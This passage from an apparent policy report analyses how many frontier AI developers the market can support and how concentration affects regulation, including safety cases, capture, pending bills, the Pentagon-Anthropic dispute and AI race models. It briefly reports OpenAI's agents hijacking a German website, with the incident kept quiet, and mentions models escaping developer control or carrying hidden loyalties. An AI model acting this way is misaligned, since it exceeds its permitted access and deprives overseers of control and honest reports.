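| 0.5 | 41% | 2.6 |
| 0.43 | 35% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 11.9 |

Nobody has measured α directly. The closest published figure comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which compared the prices for running language models with their training costs and found that price rises as training cost to the power 0.43. That probably overstates α, because models that are expensive to train are often expensive to run, and part of the higher price pays for the chips that run them.

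Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5 gives a lower estimate of α. Kimi sells for half the price of Opus. If Anthropic's research compute is ten times Moonshot's, which is a guess based on Anthropic's lead over Z.ai in 2025, then a tenfold difference in compute doubles the price, so α is 0.3. This probably understates α, because Moonshot learned some of what it knows from the leading developers and didn't pay for all the research behind its model.

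The lowest α in the table corresponds to the power law used earlier, in which a model's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. This value would be right only if customers paid in proportion to the reduction in errors. But in long tasks, a small reduction in errors can greatly increase the share of tasks finished. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of its tasks, and at 99.5 percent it finishes 61 percent.

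A range of 0.2 to 0.5 for α seems reasonable, and it gives between 2.6 and 4.3 developers. In the model, a firm that breaks even spends 1/N of its revenue on research, where N is the number of developers. At the middle cost estimate, Anthropic's accounts give a research share of 37 percent, which implies an N of 2.7, within that range. At the low cost estimate, the share is 15 percent and N is almost seven, so the accounts don't rule out a much less concentrated industry.

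### Minimum efficient scale

With a 10 percent tolerance, an efficient developer has to spend ten times its fixed cost on serving customers, or $250 billion a year at the middle cost estimate. If inference takes 30 percent of revenue, all the developers in a $200 billion market together spend $60 billion a year on it, about a quarter of what one efficient developer needs to spend. Even at the low cost estimate, the market is too small for one efficient developer.

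A 50 percent tolerance gives 1.2 developers at the middle cost and three at the low cost. If research spending stayed at $25 billion a year, the market would have to reach $2.5 trillion, close to the higher of Peterson's two requirements, for three developers to meet the 10 percent standard.

### The pace of past shakeouts

Other capital-intensive industries usually settled at two or three leading firms, and AI already has three. If the number of frontier developers kept halving every seven years, as the number of leading chipmakers did, an average of 2.5 would remain at the end of 2028, 1.8 in 2031 and 1.1 in 2036. But most of those other industries stopped consolidating at about two or three firms because customers wanted a second supplier or authorities blocked further mergers, so they give little reason to expect a monopoly in AI.

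The halving rate is more useful for the wider group of developers within six months of the best model. There were about eight in late 2026. At that rate, there would be between six and seven in 2028, five in 2031 and three in 2036. AI companies replace their products much faster than chipmakers do, so the number could fall faster.

### Why the methods disagree

Estimates of the number of surviving developers based on minimum efficient scale are so low because they leave out prices. Customers pay about three times what inference costs, which is enough to support developers far below that scale.

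The free-entry formula and Sutton's formula give consistent estimates for 2026 but can give different ones for 2036. Under the free-entry formula, the number of firms rises as the market grows unless research costs keep pace, and Sutton's theory predicts that they will. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 contain evidence both for and against that prediction.

None of these calculations allows for a slow exit by a developer that still has plenty of cash.

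### Developers that need not break even

Google, Meta and developers with state support can run their laboratories at a loss. The table shows what equal developers would earn if S were $200 billion and F were $25 billion.

| Number of developers | Earned by each before research | Profit or loss after research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| 4 | $12.5 billion | −$12.5 billion |
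| 5 | $8 billion | −$17 billion |

An annual loss of $12.5 billion would equal about 6 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 and 9 percent of Meta's. Either company could afford that to protect its main business. But each of their independent competitors would lose the same amount and would need investors to cover it.

Subsidised developers therefore tend to replace independent ones, much as Airbus took orders that McDonnell Douglas needed. In the long run, the number of developers is the larger of the number the formula allows and the number whose owners will pay whatever it takes. If Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX were all determined to stay at the frontier, the market would have four developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic might not be among them.

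This conclusion assumes that the developers are equally good. Meta and Amazon have spent heavily without reaching the frontier, and an independent developer with a better model can earn more than an equal share.

### Specialised models

More developers could survive if AI split into fields with different leaders. Suppose the $200 billion market consisted of two equal markets, such as programming and science, and research in one did not help in the other. If research cost each developer $25 billion a year, each market would support √(100/25), or two, developers, for a total of four instead of 2.8. If research for one field cost half as much as general research, the total would be 5.7.

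There were some signs of specialization in early 2025. Trevor Chow found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model on OpenRouter for programming, DeepSeek V3 for finance, and Gemini Flash 2.0 for translation and legal work. He compares AI with proprietary trading, where firms trade with their own money and several stay profitable because each has its own secret methods. Trading firms protect those secrets with lawsuits and contracts that can bar staff from joining a rival for three years, but California bans such contracts, so knowledge moves between AI companies much faster. Chow also argues that more compute has improved models at almost everything at once, which leaves little room for specialists.

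A company that led only in finance would probably not be a frontier developer under the working definition, which uses a broad index. Specialisation could therefore produce many profitable AI companies without changing the number of frontier developers.

### The American and Chinese markets

Chinese and American developers sell partly in separate markets. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. A separate market can protect its own developers only if it is large enough to pay for their research.

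China and the United States released similar numbers of frontier models in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, counts 164 that year, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American, so its definition of "frontier" is evidently broad. It also calculates a concentration index, the sum of squared percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized developers or countries. The index for developers was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to 20 equal-sized firms. The index for countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, so the equivalent number of countries fell from 3.4 to 1.8, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models.

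China's six leading AI companies together earn roughly $10 billion a year, about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. For a market of that size, the free-entry formula gives one developer at the low fixed cost and none at the middle one. A follower's fixed cost is much lower. At $2 billion a year, slightly more than Reflection AI's yearly bill for computing power, the Chinese market could support two companies. At about $600 million a year, which is what Z.ai spent in 2025, it could support four.

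State support could change this. If a single Chinese developer earned all $10 billion of revenue and kept half after serving customers, the government would need to add about $20 billion a year to reach the middle cost. That is slightly more than all of China's national chip subsidies up to 2018. Lower salaries would reduce the cost, but a shortage of advanced chips would raise it, and the developer may not be able to get enough chips even with the money.

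In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) expect that only a few firms and countries will still be able to train leading models. They treat DeepSeek as evidence that efficient design reduces the need for compute without removing the advantage of scale. Moonshot has since come closer to the frontier than its revenue would suggest, so a Chinese developer could reach the three-month limit by imitating leading models cheaply. Staying there for years would be harder, particularly if the American leaders began keeping their best models to themselves.

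If the Chinese market grew to equal the American one, the separation between them would raise the total number of developers worldwide. Two markets of $100 billion would each support two developers at the middle cost.

### Published scenarios

Chow describes four possible futures. If models stop improving, open-weight models will become good enough for most uses, and the profit will go to whoever controls products and distribution. If scaling gives weaker results, each laboratory may find its own niche. If scaling keeps working until AI can do most human work, only a few laboratories will survive. If AI advances well beyond that, even laboratories with interchangeable models could become enormously valuable, though Chow doubts that today's ideas of ownership and profit would still apply. He would bet that scaling will keep working and that the industry will consolidate as a result.

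His estimate of $152 billion to $304 billion for the data centre behind a leading 2028 training run comes from a short calculation:

1. Training GPT-4 cost about $63 million.
2. A model in 2028 would need about 300 times as much spending on compute, or $19 billion.
3. A data centre lasts four years and a run takes three months, so it can do 16 runs. If the runs have to pay for the building, it costs 16 × $19 billion, or $304 billion.
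4. A check against one of xAI's data centres suggested that the cost could be half that, or $152 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each planned to spend more than the lower figure in 2026 alone, but the money hasn't gone into giant training runs. Chow's projection implied that a leading run would cost several billion dollars by late 2026, far more than most of that year's Claude models cost. He predicted how much capital the industry would need more accurately than how the industry would use it.

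*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios that depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Low capital barriers | High capital barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | Generic AI: many companies catch up and prices fall | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell nearly the same product |
| Distinct models | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields | Big AI: each generation needs more compute, data and money |

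Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading laboratories' valuations. This fits the calculation above that those valuations require about two strong developers and wide margins. He expects chip and compute suppliers to do well in all four scenarios.

"Brent Crude AI" is the least stable of the four scenarios, because price competition between identical products tends to leave only one firm. Oil companies avoid this partly because each has limited capacity. A shortage of chips has similarly limited the capacity of AI developers, so the scenario might not last once chips become plentiful.

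### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Experts disagree sharply about how many frontier developers there will be. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a spring 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people. For 2035, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models, and 54 percent expected dozens. The question's format caused some of this split, because respondents moved a slider between those two outcomes and had no obvious way to answer six or eight. Still, only 10 percent chose a point near the middle. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected only two or three, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and over.

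On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* The 67 forecasters predicted six, with a range of 4.6 to 8.1 shown beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). According to Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which copied a related question, the definition covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in April 2023, and Meta, Amazon, Yandex and Hugging Face would also qualify if they used about ten times as much training compute. The forecast of six can't be compared directly with a count by lag, but two of the four likely additions, Yandex and Hugging Face, never came close to the frontier.

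The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital also saw five "finalists" emerge from an early round of consolidation: Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two with their cloud partners. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now at the frontier, and Meta and xAI are followers.

Forecasters have come to expect fewer new leading labs. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many labs will reach the lead within two years of their founding. In autumn 2025 the most popular answer was two or three, at 45 percent. In a later version, shown beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*, the share for none or one had risen to 50 percent and the share for two or three had fallen to 33 percent. The investor Gil, in *AI Market Clarity*, also expected few new developers of core language models because of the capital they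 need, unless someone makes a breakthrough that doesn't spread quickly.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six recent start-ups will first have a top-five model. Its middle estimates are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence, 2038 for Discovery Loop and 2039 for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. The ranges are wide, and even the one for Safe Superintelligence runs from late 2027 to 2039. Reflection's first open-weight model, released in October 2026, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index at a time when a top-five place required 54.

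Building a top-five model is easier than building one within three months of the best. Even so, if these dates are about right, a newcomer has only a small chance of joining the frontier by 2028 but a reasonable chance by 2036.

Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2030, but one developer can release many of these models.

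### Probabilities for 2028, 2031 and 2036

The probabilities in this table are our own judgement. They are for the number of frontier developers on 31 December of each year, counted under the three-month limit.

| Frontier developers | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 or 5 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 10% | 10% |

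The most likely number of frontier AI developers is three in 2028 and two in both 2031 and 2036. The probability that there will be two to five is 85 percent in 2028, 75 percent in 2031 and 65 percent in 2036.

The main reason to expect three frontier developers in 2028 is that today's leaders can probably all pay for two more years. Anthropic has the proceeds from its listing, Google has its parent company's money, and OpenAI has large commitments from investors. The chance that all three are still at the frontier then is about 45 percent. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from release schedules, which put Google outside the limit for part of 2026. Moonshot, Meta, xAI and Amazon are also close enough that one good release could add a fourth developer.

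By 2031, research costs could have outgrown what some developers can raise, so a wave of exits is more likely than in the next two years. The estimates for 2036 shift further towards one or two developers because ten years is long enough for automated research to give one company a lasting lead. They also allow for six or more because frontier progress could slow enough for others to catch up.

The chance that the count includes at least one Chinese developer is about 25 percent in 2028, 30 percent in 2031 and 35 percent in 2036. With a six-month limit, the count will probably be higher, most likely five to nine developers in 2028 and three to eight in 2036.

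### What would change the estimates

The next table shows how these judgements for 2031 would change if each event happened before the end of 2029.

| Event | Chance of one or two developers in 2031 | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 45% | 30% |
| Funding collapse | 65% | 15% |
| Automated research lengthens rivals' lags | 75% | 10% |
| Progress at the frontier slows sharply | 20% | 60% |
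| Authorities block mergers among leading developers | 40% | 30% |
| The United States nationalises its leading laboratories | 75% | 10% |

A funding collapse would hit OpenAI hardest among the leaders. Peterson cites a Financial Times report that the company expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. That is more than twice the $122 billion that investors committed in its record round. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, saw warning signs in October, including a $20 billion cut to OpenAI's revenue forecast and price wars set off by Chinese open-weight models. A sale of OpenAI wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of frontier developers. There would still be three if Microsoft bought it and kept the laboratory running, but only two if Google bought it.

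Automated research could reduce the number of frontier developers even if all of them had plenty of money. Signs of this would be a lead of more than three months in public models that lasts for a year or more, or strong evidence that one company's unreleased models are that far ahead.

Slower progress would have the opposite effect, because followers would catch up with the leaders. If customers spent $500 billion a year and research still cost $25 billion, the free-entry formula would give four or five developers. The effect of a deliberate slowdown is harder to predict. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown by the largest companies would strengthen their position just as others are trying to catch up. Followers would gain on the leaders if only the leaders slowed down, but rules that bound everyone could preserve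 the current ranking for much longer.

Antitrust action would probably have little effect on the number of frontier developers before 2031, because leading developers are unlikely to merge anyway. Traders in Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* gave a 9 percent chance that any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's laboratory, xAI and Meta's laboratory would merge, though only about a dozen people had traded. Authorities could also reduce the number by accident, for example by separating Google DeepMind from Google, because the laboratory would lose the parent that can pay for its research.

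Nationalisation could combine the American leaders into a single project, leaving one frontier developer in the United States and perhaps one in China. More than 60 percent of the experts Brandt and Segal surveyed thought that nationalising a laboratory would concentrate frontier capabilities, and a similar share thought a serious accident would too. More than 65 percent expected a major open-weight frontier release to spread those capabilities. Such a release would add followers quickly, but it would add frontier developers only if some followers could pay to develop the next model.

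## Government oversight of few or many developers

A regulator can get to know three companies well but would struggle to keep up with thirty. However, it would find it much harder to close one company out of three than one out of thirty.

### What a regulator gains from few developers

A government can check a small number of developers closely. If it placed 100 specialists inside each one, at $500,000 a year per person, three developers would require 300 people and $150 million a year. The 47 language-model developers on the OECD's list would require 4,700 people and about $2.4 billion a year. The cost per developer, $50 million, is 0.2 percent of the middle estimate for a year of frontier research, and a shortage of qualified people would probably limit oversight more than a shortage of money.

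The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry starting from nothing. The institute also warns that a rule requiring assessment before release is only as strong as the agency that enforces it. In the United States that agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

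American bank supervisors already work inside the largest banks. In 2012 more than 100 examiners from two agencies had desks at JPMorgan Chase. They failed to stop the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank about $6.2 billion, partly because neither agency had stationed anyone in the office that made the trades. Evaluators at an AI developer could make the same mistake if they saw only the models about to go on sale and not those used internally.

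A small number of developers also suits regulation by safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it and the regulator checks it for flaws. Britain adopted this method for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It works for systems that vary too much for a single rulebook, such as frontier models, which also change every few months.

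Experts have to read every case. If a review takes ten specialists three months and a developer releases four major models a year, each developer needs ten full-time reviewers, and thirty developers would need 300. A common rulebook costs about the same to write for three companies as for thirty.

A safety case is worthless if the people who review it don't read it carefully. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40 percent of the hazards in the safety case "open" and more than 30 percent unclassified. The defence ministry team that accepted the document hadn't read it closely enough to notice.

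### Three federal bills and California's plan

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for a state regime on 18 November.

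| Proposal | Who assesses developers | Main power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | Federal safety standards, power to block release, limits on the pace of development |
| California's recommendations | Independent testers and monitors | State safety standards, emergency shutdown, a cap on AI that designs its own successor |

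The SAFE AI Act depends most on there being few developers, because government staff would test each company's models before the company used them, even internally. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic has recently released a new leading model about every three months, and at that pace it would release about six more in that time.

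The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, sorts developers by revenue and AI spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier, who can see its internal records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this top tier covers roughly five companies. A middle tier, which starts at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending, requires annual audits. Reflection AI's computing bill alone would reach that spending level in seven months.

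*Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that California's plan would have the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies. California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start on the legislation in January. The frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so one state can regulate all three. A more dispersed industry would be harder for one state to regulate.

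The White House has also acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current practice of approving advanced models before release. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Capture and dependence on company expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Concentration makes capture easier because each large company gains more from a favourable rule and can lobby without organising dozens of competitors. It also leaves the regulator's specialists with few other places to work.

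Aircraft certification shows how capture and dependence on expertise reinforce each other. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of approving new designs. By 2018 Boeing was certifying 96 percent of its own work, according to an FAA official cited by the New York Times. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them.

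Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

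The FAA has delegated certification work to about 80 organisations, many of them small, so a shortage of manufacturers doesn't fully explain why it delegates. It also does so because the people who understand a design best usually work for the company that made it, which is true of AI as well. But regulators can learn something by comparing companies. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, judges each company's costs partly against the others', and British law requires a special review of mergers between water companies because each merger removes a comparison. A regulator overseeing only one AI developer could not make such comparisons.

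Regulators also depend on companies to report accidents. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet. Evaluators based at OpenAI would have had a better chance of finding out.

Private verifiers would also have a conflict of interest. A verifier with only three to five large clients could lose a third of its income if one left. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore requires an annual report to Congress on verifiers' independence from the industry.

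Anthropic has proposed looser rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the law would override some state rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

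This shows lobbying, but not yet capture. Within seven weeks of Politico's report, Congress had three stronger proposals, all of which would leave stronger state laws in place. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a broader accusation from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He says Anthropic has almost captured the organisations meant to hold it accountable, because some were afraid to criticise it and risk losing future funding. Hendrycks didn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't check the claim.

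### Developers too important to shut down

Governments hesitate to punish a company severely when many others depend on it. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. In 2016 a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that senior Justice Department officials had rejected a recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared that prosecution would harm the financial system.

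The Credit Suisse rescue also left Switzerland with one global bank instead of two. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding Credit Suisse down, but in March 2023 they arranged its sale to UBS, with a government guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses. The combined bank's assets were about twice the country's annual output.

Investors expect governments to rescue very large banks, so they lend to them at lower interest rates. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this advantage had been worth between $15 billion and $70 billion a year to the largest American banks. If investors came to expect governments to rescue the leading AI developers too, those developers could borrow more cheaply than new entrants, and regulation would have made the market more concentrated.

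Suspending an AI model is easier than closing a bank, because customers can go back to the previous version, usually only a few months older, or switch to a competitor. But if the government shut down a developer, its competitors might not have enough chips to serve all its customers. Closing Anthropic, for example, would also hurt the companies that are building data centres for it. Governments will probably be willing to suspend a model but reluctant to close a leading developer.

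Regulators can also impose milder penalties. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the plane at 38 a month. An AI regulator could similarly limit the computing power a developer uses for research, or forbid it to release new models while letting existing services continue.

### Failures that reach every customer

When there are few developers, the same fault can also affect many customers. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots.

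If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious fault in a year, and all have equal market shares, then on average 5 percent of customers are affected each year, however many developers there are. With more developers, serious faults happen more often, but each affects a smaller share of customers.

| Developers | Chance that a fault affects every customer | Chance that at least one developer has a fault |
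|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 10 | almost zero | 40% |

More developers therefore reduce the risk of simultaneous failures, such as hospitals and banks all losing a service at once, but increase the risk of disasters that a single faulty model could cause, for example by escaping its developer's control.

The table exaggerates the benefit of having several developers, because their faults are unlikely to be independent. Leading developers train on similar data with similar methods, rent computing power from the same few companies, and sometimes learn from each other's outputs. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on the others.

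The American market for infant formula shows how a regulator can face a choice between safety and supply. In February 2022 Abbott closed a factory that made about a fifth of the country's formula, after inspectors found dangerous bacteria there. The retail data firm Datasembly reported that 43 percent of formula products were out of stock by early May. Regulators then let in foreign brands they had previously kept out, and the factory reopened in June. An AI regulator could prepare for such a choice by requiring hospitals and other critical users to keep a second AI supplier ready.

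### Private power and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments sometimes depend on a company so much that they protect it. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, to separate it from its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department relied on AT&T for military research and argued against the separation. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep the manufacturing arm, and the company was not broken up until 1984.

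Corrigan reports that the government still made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents without charge, and that innovation building on them outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent. AT&T had invented an answering machine but kept it off the market because it might harm the telephone business. An AI developer without rivals could similarly keep its best models to itself.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic went differently, largely because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or, on the contradictory premise that the military needed Claude, to use emergency powers to compel its cooperation.

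The government chose the first option but gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that Claude was hard to replace. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

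Anthropic's power did not rival the government's, but the government couldn't easily ruin the company. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the Pentagon could not have switched to OpenAI. It would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or take control of the company.

The dispute also shows a risk of relying on the state to make AI safer, because the developer wanted limits and the government refused them. A government that is both regulator and customer may use its safety powers to get a product it wants. Parliaments and courts can guard against this, but a supplier has more bargaining power if the military can't replace it.

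### A single Western project

Some proposals would merge the leading Western developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The fullest analysis of the idea is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good but is very unsure.

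One argument for merging is that it could reduce racing, since a developer without Western rivals would have less reason to neglect safety for speed. But Forethought thinks regulation could also reduce racing between several companies. The effect on China is less clear. Pooling American computing power could extend the American lead and leave more time for caution, or it could prompt China to create its own merged project. A large project might also become slow and bureaucratic.

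A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small ones. Forethought thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. It accepts that it may be wrong, and a merger would look much better if only a single project could be secured against China.

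Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to spot misconduct in each other's models, such as a hidden loyalty to particular people. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access. A single project would lack both checks and would work closely with the government, so a small group could more easily use it to seize permanent control. Laws could limit the project, but its leaders might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

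Critics reply that every extra project is another chance to build a dangerous AI, as in the last column of the table above. This matters most if one such system would be catastrophic and if projects fail for different reasons. Other critics think a merger would greatly slow progress, which would help if safety research needs time but do harm if China kept its pace. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

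Forethought also denies that economies of scale make a single project inevitable. It argues that two projects can each cover their costs if revenue is more than double the cost of training. This argument leaves out the cost of serving customers and the fall in prices when a second firm enters. The free-entry formula includes both, and at the middle cost estimate it still implies that two developers can survive.

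Some proposals fall between one project and several. Forethought suggests that a central project could do the expensive first stage of training and the safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Another proposal would make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This second approach resembles AT&T's patent settlement and would preserve several developers without letting them all reach the frontier at once.

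### What oversight of the leaders misses

Rules for leading developers do little about followers that publish comparable models months later. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a tenth of that. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were also below the threshold. If Anthropic had trained even one larger model, the company would still have duties under the bill, but the reporting rules for new frontier models wouldn't apply to its smaller ones.

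The threshold would also miss more models each year. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year. The summary of the July version mentions a power for the regulator to raise the threshold, but not to lower it. The size tiers would also leave Moonshot out of the top tier, since its revenue of about $1 billion a year is far below the $5 billion required.

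An emergency order can stop a company from offering a model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A final order under the July version lasts 90 days unless the government renews it, and the shortest estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading models is 93 days. Blocking a leader's model could therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability by as little as three months, or by six or seven months in cybersecurity.

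That delay is still useful if governments plan for it. Regulators can test the leaders' models to learn what followers may soon publish, which gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and laboratories that make DNA time to tighten their checks on orders. Regulators can also set rules for the companies that host open-weight models, though not for everyone who runs one on their own hardware. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and an American regulator can't place evaluators at those developers without China's agreement.

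## Whether more rivals means less safety

A developer that fears losing its lead may cut its testing short. In most formal models of technology races, extra competitors make this worse, but in several of them the size of the lead matters more than the number of rivals. The evidence from real industries is mixed, but competition seems to do the most harm where an unsafe product would hurt someone other than the customer.

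### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race to build the first powerful AI, in which only the winner's AI matters. The race has five parts:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c. Chance sets it between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
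3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

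The larger μ is, the less a team can gain by dropping precautions. If μ is 1, a team that drops all of them can make up for any shortfall in capability, but if μ is 10, it can make up for a shortfall of at most a tenth of the capability range.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival succeed is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

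s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least en. An extra team raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less reason to care how safe its AI would be if it did, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 67 percent with three. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, the chance is zero with two teams and 33 percent with three.

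Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with e at 1.

| What each team knows | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
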